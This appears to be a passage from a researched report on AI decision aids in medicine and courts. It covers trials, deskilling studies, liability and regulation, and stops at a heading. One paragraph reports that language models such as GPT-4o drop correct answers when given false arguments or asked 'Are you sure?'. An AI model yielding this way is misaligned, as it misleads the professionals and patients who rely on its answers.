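The simplest explanation is that treatment rarely fails in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable result for any new tool. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer, with 14 in the tool's group and 17 in the other. Detecting a modest effect on them would take more than 100,000 patients.

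Many patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when so many illnesses get better by themselves. A child with a cold, for example, will usually be well within two weeks with or without an unnecessary antibiotic.

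AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits in the first study. If 1 in 50 such errors leads to a treatment failure, it would prevent only one or two failures per 1,000 visits. The trial could not distinguish a benefit of that size from none.

How officers responded to alerts would have further reduced any benefit. The trial introduced no new incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study found a clear effect only with a campaign. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics. So some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult already and may have kept what they had learned, which would make the two groups more alike.

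A less encouraging explanation is that the tool improved the records more than the care. Physicians in both studies judged quality from what officers had written, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. In the trial, officers could also copy its suggestions into the notes. A fuller note may mean that the officer examined the patient more thoroughly or only wrote more down. The largest reduction in the first study fits this explanation, because it was in history-taking errors, which a longer note can most easily correct.

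The trial found little sign of change in several specific decisions. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, and officers without it gave them to 79%. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose or start treating high blood pressure, or to recognise malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed improvements.

Officers with the tool chose slightly cheaper antibiotics, which saved about 15 US cents per patient. The model cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the software.

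The outcomes may also be poor measures of good care. In the first study, patients whose officer had prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines). They may have been satisfied because they got the pills they wanted. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient could go to another clinic, which would make the officer's care look worse.

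Fourteen days is also too short to see some benefits. The boy with the heart defect might have seemed well two weeks after going home with a diagnosis of a cold, and a trial would then have counted his treatment as a success. Untreated high blood pressure can cause damage over many years.

### A risk score for judges

Outside medicine, some American courts use a much simpler tool, a formula called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his or her criminal history to score the risk that, if released before trial, the defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. Each jurisdiction sets its own second formula, which turns the scores into a recommendation to release the defendant without a deposit or to require cash bail.

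*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly assigned whether the judge received an AI score in each case. Judges who received the score saw it before deciding, so this was AI-first work. The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests, an interim sample of around 40% of the trial's cases.

When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so the judge still disagreed with it about a quarter of the time. In most of these disagreements, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision.

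It is hard to tell whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. A mistake is visible if the judge releases someone who is then arrested again, but if the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the two groups, because random assignment makes them alike on average.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 150 are arrested again and 600 are not. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 140 are arrested again and 580 are not. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would not be arrested again if released. The judge releases 20 fewer of them with the score, so the score must lead to 20 more unnecessary bail decisions. It also prevents 10 releases that would have ended in arrest. If both kinds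 of mistake count equally, the score causes 10 more mistakes overall.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the score more often, but they found no significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total. They also found no good evidence that the judge overruled the score in the right cases.

Following the formula automatically would have produced more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge made, and so would following Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts. The researchers estimated that the judge should see the score only for defendants with many risk factors, but this would have lowered the mistake rate by just one percentage point.

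The paper describes one judge's decisions in one county, and the full trial could produce a different result. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

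*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial by the same research group, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges there were harsher than the recommendations, often imposing cash bail when the recommendation was release. The published figures imply that judges disagreed with the recommendation in about 58% of cases when they didn't see it and 52% when they did. When it favoured release, they released about 20% of defendants without seeing it and 28% after seeing it.

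In both states, showing judges the recommendation raised agreement with it by about six percentage points. The recommendation was harsher than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. This suggests that a judge needs to know how the local formula works before treating disagreement with it as a sign of having been too harsh or too lenient.

Imai and colleagues also argue that bail can be the wrong decision even when an arrest is predicted correctly. Some defendants would be arrested again only if released, so bail could prevent a crime. Others would be arrested again whatever the judge decided, and some only if the judge imposed bail. A risk score that predicts what happens after release can't identify which defendants bail would stop. A judge could therefore get better at identifying risky defendants without preventing more crime, just as a clinical officer could diagnose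 more colds correctly without helping anyone recover sooner.

As a remedy, they propose a score that weighs what would happen under each possible decision. No researcher can observe both outcomes for the same defendant, so to estimate the score, the researchers have to assume they know everything relevant that the judge knew. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the judges there made these first decisions from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files.

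## Does regular consultation weaken the professional's own competence?

The clinical officers in Nairobi triggered fewer red alerts over the weeks, perhaps because they were learning from AI Consult. But a professional who consults a system every day could become worse at judging cases without it.

An experienced radiologist who regularly consults an AI system may lose skills through disuse, known as deskilling. A trainee who has always worked with one may never acquire those skills. Anyone who learns from a system can also learn its mistakes. If software repeatedly labels one kind of melanoma benign, a trainee who trusts it will come to regard those moles as harmless.

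These problems need different tests. A deskilled professional performs worse than she used to. A trainee has no earlier performance to compare against, so researchers have to compare her with trainees who learned without the system. Someone who has learned the system's mistakes may still do well on an ordinary test, because most of what she learned is right. The harm appears when she has to check the system on cases it gets wrong.

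### How a skill could fade

The most obvious cause is lack of practice, since a professional who hands over a task does it less often. She may also search less carefully with a system's help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments on this. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when software was also looking for growths. In the other, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

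A less obvious cause is lack of feedback. A doctor who works alone learns from each case in which the patient's later illness or recovery shows whether she was right. If she saw the system's answer before settling on her own, she can learn from the outcome how good the assisted decision was, but not how well she would have done alone.

The radiologist could treat the system's answers as feedback instead, but some of that feedback would be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays with independent errors, she and the system disagreed about 290. If she assumed the system was always right, she would correct a real mistake in 170 of those cases and wrongly conclude that she had made one in the other 120. The system would also confirm 30 of her mistakes.

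A professional who does poor work without the system may have lost an ability, or may only have got used to relying on help. A doctor who can still search thoroughly might recover her performance soon after the system goes away, whereas one who has lost the ability would need retraining.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their examinations tend to prevent more cancers.

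In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the program. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

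| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, program off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, program on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the program, detection fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 points. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

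In the last row of the table, the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations with the program on than before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. This is puzzling because such programs raised detection by an average of eight points in an analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues. If the Polish doctors had become worse only at working alone, they should have found adenomas in well over 28.4% of examinations with the program on.

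One explanation is that the doctors searched less both with and without the program, which made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could also have distorted the randomised trials. If doctors who regularly use a program do worse without it, the comparison group in a trial will also do worse, making the program look more useful than it is.

Another explanation is that the doctors were busier. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the program arrived and 1,382 in the three months after. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry would find fewer adenomas whether the program was on or off. The study has no record of how long they spent looking, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

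The patients also differed. Their median age was 62 before the program arrived and 59 after, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or over. However, they did not know why 37% of the patients had a colonoscopy, and patients from a waiting list may differ in ways that nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the season as a possible explanation.

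The fall was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's drop could be due to chance. Groups that do unusually well in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, which may explain why the groups that started highest fell the most, but not why detection fell overall.

It is unclear how much the fall mattered to patients. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations both before and after the program was introduced. They found six cancers before and eight after. The fall may therefore have been mostly in less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a large change in how often doctors found them.

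In a letter to the journal about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the change may be "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on the program to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the program is off or wrong.

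Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried than van de Sande and colleagues, whose letter appeared next to theirs. They pointed out that the Polish study did not count serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are harder to see. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions, but said their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

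### Studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) 5 mm or larger.

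| | Before | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences among the doctors and among the patients.

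This does not rule out deskilling. The data are compatible with the experienced doctors' rate having fallen to about 23% or risen to about 31%, so the loss could have been almost as large as in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the average of 17 months between the first and last phases. An unchanged rate could mean that they improved less than they would have without the program. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

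Pedersen and colleagues also counted how many doctors got better or worse, and found a fairly even mix. This is weak evidence, because a doctor who does 100 examinations in each phase can easily go up or down by ten points by chance.

In the Polish study, doctors alternated between days with the program and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the program is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a lost ability. But a hospital that buys such a program will probably keep it, so its doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the program fails.

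In a longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed a detection program in half the colonoscopy rooms at one centre and followed the doctors for three years. They analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients seen with the program to similar patients seen without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving even when they worked without the program, while the less successful ones showed no significant change.

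The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study's result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that some of the study team had developed the program. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some loss of skill. The editorial says the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that study included only experienced ones.

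A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without the program found larger adenomas more often and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the program distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, the patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined without the program may have had more cancer.

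This comparison raises a doubt about how the Polish and Japanese studies measured skill, although it is not about lost skill itself. A doctor could keep up her detection rate by finding many tiny growths while getting worse at finding the dangerous ones. The Norwegian study is less prone to this problem because it excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of early detection, no randomised trial has yet shown that these programs reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it.

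### Engineers and accountants

The clearest experimental evidence on failing to acquire a skill comes from software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, which Shen and Tamkin published as the preprint *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

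The engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was especially clear on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Engineers need this ability to check an assistant's work, so relying on the assistant may have left them less able to notice when it was wrong.

The trial tested what engineers learned from one task, so it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had or that the gap would last. An engineer who uses the same tools for months might catch up or fall further behind.

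Lenharo also describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and others of accountants who had used an automated system, one without AI, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had not been checking their own answers against the system's. It had done the work for them, so this is an example of losing skills through lack of practice rather than through regular second opinions.

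Many clinicians expect something similar to happen to them. In an American survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey doesn't show that they have lost skills, though, and people can lose skills without noticing.

### When AI improves unaided diagnosis

In other experiments, people judged better on their own after working with an AI system. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, asked medical novices to diagnose possible lung cancers from CT scans. In the first of two field experiments, the novices trained with or without an AI system's input, then diagnosed a set of scans with or without that input.

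| Training | Diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 68% |
| Without AI | With AI | 75% |
| With AI | Without AI | 71% |
| With AI | With AI | 81% |

Only the first and third rows compare how novices performed alone. Training with AI raised their accuracy by three points, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to six. They gave fewer false alarms but also seem to have missed more cancers. The share they caught fell by about five points, though this could be due to chance.

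Those who trained with AI also used it better. When the system was right, they gave a different answer 16% of the time, compared with 23% for novices who first used it during diagnosis. When it was wrong, the two groups differed from it about equally often (65% and 67%), so training with AI did not make them noticeably more likely to accept its mistakes.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence of learning. One group had the system's help with the first 15 of 30 scans, then diagnosed the last 15 alone. On those, their accuracy was ten percentage points higher than that of novices who had never had help, and the share of cancers they caught was also ten points higher. Another group trained with only the system's probability of cancer for each scan, without the features that explained it. Working alone, they were right 82% of the time, about five points more often than novices who had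 never had help.

He and colleagues think the novices learned because the system left part of the work to them. Unlike a block of working code, a probability of cancer doesn't finish the job, so the novice still has to look at the scan and decide. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. They also did not compare the system with a teacher commenting on the same scans, so a good teacher might have achieved as much or more.

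The novices started with little skill to lose and diagnosed only a few dozen scans. Their results do not contradict the Polish study, because a system can teach a beginner what to look for and still make an expert less attentive.

### Why doctors should make different mistakes

Training with the same AI system can make each doctor more accurate but make agreement between them a less reliable sign that they are right. Suppose two doctors each read 80 of 100 scans correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so 94% of their agreements are correct. Suppose they then train with the same system. Each now reads 85 scans correctly, but they have picked up some of the same blind spots and are both wrong on 10. They are both right on 80, so 89% of their agreements are correct.

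If further tests settled every disagreement, the first pair would leave 4 mistakes uncorrected and the second pair would leave 10. Patients would be worse off with the second pair, even though each doctor had improved.

He and colleagues looked for this effect in their novices. Doctors at the hospital where they ran the experiments often ask for a second opinion on a suspicious scan, and for a third if the first two disagree. To imitate this, the researchers randomly drew three novices who had worked under the same conditions and let the third decide whenever the first two disagreed. They then compared the results with what three novices of the same accuracy would achieve if their errors were independent.

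In the first experiment, novices who never had AI fell 6 points short of that benchmark, those who had it only in training fell 7 points short, and those who had it during diagnosis fell 2 points short. These figures imply that asking colleagues raised accuracy from 68% to about 70% for novices without AI, from 71% to about 73% for those who had it only in training, and from 75% to about 82% for those who had it only during diagnosis.

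Training with AI made the novices slightly more accurate but no more useful as a check on one another. In the second experiment, the group that had AI for the first 15 scans did better when they worked alone on the rest. They were more accurate and fell 3 points short of the benchmark, compared with 6 points for novices who never had AI.

He and colleagues suggest that novices who use the system on real cases develop their own ways of reading a scan, while those who only train with it learn the same lessons. This explanation is a guess, and the simulated groups never discussed a case. But the finding gives hospitals a reason to measure which errors their doctors share as well as how many they make, because excellent doctors who all trained on one system could add little by giving each other second opinions.

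### What applies to second opinions

The colonoscopy program marks a growth before the doctor has finished looking, and the coding assistant helped engineers do the task itself, so neither gave a second opinion. A professional who consults an AI only after reaching her own answer still examines every case, so she keeps most of the practice that the Polish doctors and the engineers may have missed.

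A radiologist who records her own answer before consulting an AI system may still search less carefully because she knows the system will check it, just as people proofread less thoroughly when they know an editor will read the text next. The recorded answer doesn't show how hard she looked. In the mammogram experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, readers did worse when they merely expected help.

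Deciding before consulting the AI can also become a formality. A busy doctor may type a quick guess and wait for the AI's answer, or skip the guess altogether, as some physicians did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

Professionals can also learn from a second opinion. Radiologists often don't find out whether they were right, and a system that comments on every answer could show them what they overlook. Whether they learn more truths than errors depends on how they respond when the system disagrees with them. A radiologist who goes back to the X-ray and finds the missed fracture has learned to see it, but one who only notes the disagreement may be learning the system's mistakes.

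The closest evidence on this arrangement is weak. The Nairobi officers wrote their plans before AI Consult commented, but red alerts may have dropped partly because the officers wrote notes to pass the check. The experiment with health claims found no lasting benefit from seeing the evidence before the AI's answer. A direct test would follow three groups of professionals for months: one deciding before seeing the system's answer, one seeing the answer first, and one working alone. It would then compare how well each group judged without the system.

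### Skills worth keeping

Some lost skills are not worth saving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says the technology improved so much over the next 15 to 20 years that surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

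His example holds only if the new method can also handle its own failures. Until it can, somebody needs the old skill. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026), an opinion piece by a training specialist in mental health care, makes this point about surgical robots that fail during an operation. It adds that many health systems cannot afford these robots, so a surgeon trained only with one may be of limited use there.

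A professional who uses the system for second opinions has another reason to keep her skill, even if the system is always available. Its agreement is informative only because she has made her own judgement. In the X-ray example, 96% of agreements were correct when the radiologist was right 80% of the time and the system 85%. If her accuracy slips to 70%, that figure falls to 93%, and unnoticed mistakes rise from 3 to 4.5 per 100 X-rays. When she and the system disagree, her chance of being right drops from 41% to 29%, so she has less reason to trust her own judgement in the cases where the system needs checking.

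If she has also learned the system's mistakes, the damage is greater and harder to see. She and the system will agree more often, which will look like progress to anyone who doesn't check the answers.

### Ways to protect a skill

The most common proposal is to work regularly without the system. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of ordinary or simulated work with the AI switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov want such sessions for trainees, along with formal tests of competence and lessons on the growths that AI programs tend to miss.

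The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided sessions are enough. After the program arrived, the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it (648 of 1,382), far more than any practice scheme would probably require. If the program caused the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also had rooms with and without a program, but their detection did not fall. Sessions may work better if doctors get feedback on what they missed, but neither study tested that.

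Switching off a useful system also deprives the patients seen on those days of its benefit. Simulated cases avoid this problem, but a doctor may be more careful in a simulation than on a busy afternoon.

Aviation is the usual model. The magazine Chief Learning Officer notes that pilots still practise landing by hand even though airliners rely heavily on automation. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. This evidence supports the case for practice, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many X-rays a radiologist should read unaided each month.

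Van de Sande and colleagues also propose auditing performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that looks only at combined results could miss a decline, because the system's help would hide it. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after it. It could reach that number by pooling its doctors' cases, but it could not judge one doctor reliably within a few months. For individuals, a periodic test on cases with known answers would be more practical, since the hospital can include as many cases of disease as it likes.

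Hospitals have begun to act without waiting for better evidence. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. At the conference Tanner covered, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and that hospitals need to work out which skills to retain. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

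If a professional records her own diagnosis before consulting the system, she can later check whether her first answers were right as often this year as last year, and whether her mistakes increasingly match the system's. Expecting a check may make her careless, so it is worth comparing these results with a few sessions in which she knows that no check will follow.

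## Who answers for the decision when the professional and the AI disagree?

The professional answers for the decision, whether she follows the AI system or overrules it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), an article on medical ethics, argues that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgement. This leaves open what she should do when the system contradicts her, and whether she can simply carry on when it agrees.

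### The rule of disagreement

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, a physician may proceed if an AI system confirms her diagnosis, but must ask another physician for a second opinion if the system's diagnosis contradicts hers.

Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors settle disagreements. A colleague who disagrees with a physician can explain why and listen to her reasons. One of them may then change their mind, or both may see that they need another test. Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system finds patterns in data and can't give or respond to reasons. The physician must then either adopt a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain why it is wrong. Another physician could also share responsibility for the result.

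They compare the system to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the physician can discuss it with him. In their view, she could not simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record, because he can no longer answer for it. But his opinion would still be evidence and should make her less sure of her own.

Language models respond to arguments, but not always for good reasons, so arguing with one is a poor substitute for asking another physician. GPT-4o, as described earlier, often gave up right answers when it received plausible but false arguments. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) cites a test in which asking ten language models "Are you sure?" led them to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

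The rule also depends on the physician deciding first. In their short article on the proposal, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that she might look at the system's answer and fit her own diagnosis to it, so that no disagreement ever arises. They suggest software that only reacts to a diagnosis she has already made. If that software used a language model, it would also have to hide her diagnosis from the model to keep the model from copying it.

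A hospital would also have to define disagreement. If a physician puts the risk of cancer at 10% and the system's estimate is 25%, one workable definition would count this as a disagreement only if the two figures led to different tests or treatment.

### Does agreement need checking too?

Kempt and Nagel write that a physician whose opinion matches the second opinion has "no reason to assume they could be mistaken". Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out by comparing their reasoning. A physician can't do that with an opaque system, so she needs another reason to treat its answer as confirmation.

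The melanoma experiment by Wies and colleagues supports them on this point. When the clinicians and the system agreed on a diagnosis, they were wrong 15% of the time.

Jongsma and Sand then argue that if agreement and disagreement need the same justification, the rule should require another physician in both cases. The system would then save no time, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule. They suggest other remedies, such as making systems easier to interpret and training doctors to monitor a system's accuracy and data quality. They also accept that opacity matters less for simple visual tasks, such as recognising skin cancer.

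However, agreements and disagreements with the AI can both need justification without both needing another physician. In the X-ray example with independent errors, the radiologist was wrong in 4% of agreements and 59% of disagreements, so it makes sense for a colleague to spend more time on the disagreements.

### One case under each rule

Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could mean a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. Suppose the physician suspects a stomach problem and plans to send the patient home, and an AI system has been given her notes but not her diagnosis.

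If the system suspects the heart, Kempt and Nagel's rule requires her to call a colleague, and the patient waits. If the system suspects the stomach, as she does, the patient goes home. The rule provides no further check if both are wrong.

Jongsma and Sand would want her to consider why the system agrees. She may have noted that the pain follows meals but left out that it also comes on when the patient climbs stairs. In that case, the system's agreement is weak evidence about the patient's heart. She can add the missing fact and ask again, which takes a minute. If the rule also required her to consult a colleague when the system agreed, the patient would have to wait whatever the system answered.

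*A Relational Framework* recommends that clinicians investigate a disagreement. The clinician checks what information the system had and lacked, and whether its makers intended it for such a case. She then tries another method or seeks another opinion if the stakes justify it. For this patient, a heart tracing and a blood test might be more useful than a third opinion.

To compare the trade-offs over many cases, suppose a colleague reads some or all of the 1,000 X-rays from the earlier example. The colleague is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the radiologist's and the system's. When the radiologist and the system disagree, the majority of the three decides. When they agree but the colleague disagrees, the patient has another scan, which gives the correct answer.

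| | Colleague's readings | Extra scans | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, colleague reads disagreements only | 290 | 0 | 88 |
| Independent errors, colleague reads everything | 1,000 | 160 | 64 |
| Both wrong in 10% of cases, colleague reads disagreements only | 150 | 0 | 130 |
| Both wrong in 10% of cases, colleague reads everything | 1,000 | 230 | 50 |

If the radiologist and the system make independent errors, having a colleague read every X-ray instead of only the disputed ones takes 710 more readings and 160 more scans, and corrects 24 more mistakes. At three minutes per reading, that is about 35 hours of a radiologist's time. If the radiologist and the system share more errors, it takes 850 more readings and 230 more scans, and corrects 80 more mistakes. Checking the cases where they agree is therefore more worthwhile when their errors overlap more, although a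 real colleague would also struggle with the hardest X-rays and correct fewer mistakes.

Besides rechecking a random sample of cases where the doctor and the AI agree, a hospital could have a colleague review every case where it would be especially dangerous for both to be wrong, such as a decision to send home a patient with possible heart disease.

### A recorded disagreement in court

A physician who overrules an AI system may have to defend that decision later. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) examines this problem in English law. Under the test from two cases, Bolam and Bolitho, a doctor is broadly not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. The article argues that a system's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use it, and that her duties should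 also depend on whether her institution has endorsed the system and whether the system meets minimum standards of transparency.

The article emphasizes record-keeping. If software stores its warnings, a patient's lawyer can show that the doctor saw one and dismissed it, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. In the earlier screening example, a radiologist who overrules 100 of the system's objections will be right about 99 times, but the court will hear only the case of the woman who had cancer.

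In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how potential jurors see this. They had 1,334 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The accounts differed only in their details about AI. The table shows the share of readers who sided with the patient.

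| What readers learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning fared worse than one who had used no AI, by 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. When the AI had made the same mistake as she did, she fared only slightly better than with no AI, and the differences could be due to chance. Telling readers the AI's error rate clearly helped her in the brain-bleed case, but the effects in the cancer case were smaller and could also be due to chance.

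These readers answered individually online. A real jury hears expert witnesses, receives instructions from a judge and discusses the case, any of which could change the result.

If radiologists expect juries to react this way, they may defer to the system even when they think it is wrong. In the screening example, deferring to every objection would mean about 93 needless recalls for each extra cancer found. Radiologists may instead avoid consulting the system so that no warning can be used against them, but they would then lose its help with their mistakes. Bernstein and colleagues did not study what radiologists do, so neither reaction is certain.

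Doctors' concern about responsibility varies widely. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combines four surveys in which 132 of 275 respondents cited the lack of accountability for an AI system's misdiagnosis as a concern. The share ranged from 12% in one survey to 85% in another.

### Laws and professional guidance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias.

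The article has no rule for when a doctor should overrule a system, and it requires a second person only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second person must therefore check the match even when the first agrees with the system, much as Jongsma and Sand's argument would suggest.

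These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including some in courts, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains which programs do not count as medical devices and so are not subject to the agency's device rules. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images cannot qualify, so software for reading mammograms remains a device.

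This condition would help a physician who disagrees with a system check the evidence behind its advice. But it governs how the agency classifies software and doesn't settle whether a doctor was negligent. A language model can also produce a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

Professional bodies leave responsibility with the person who decides. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, takes a position close to Jongsma and Sand's. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it expects physicians who follow an AI recommendation to be able to explain why, and those who depart from it to document their reasons. Britain's General Medical Council advises doctors that they remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI.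 Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name.

A note written at the time of the disagreement protects a professional better than an explanation given after a lawsuit begins. A radiologist might record that the system flagged an old scar already visible on a scan two years earlier. Such a note also shows a colleague what to check, which a note saying only "disagree with AI" does not.

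### What patients want

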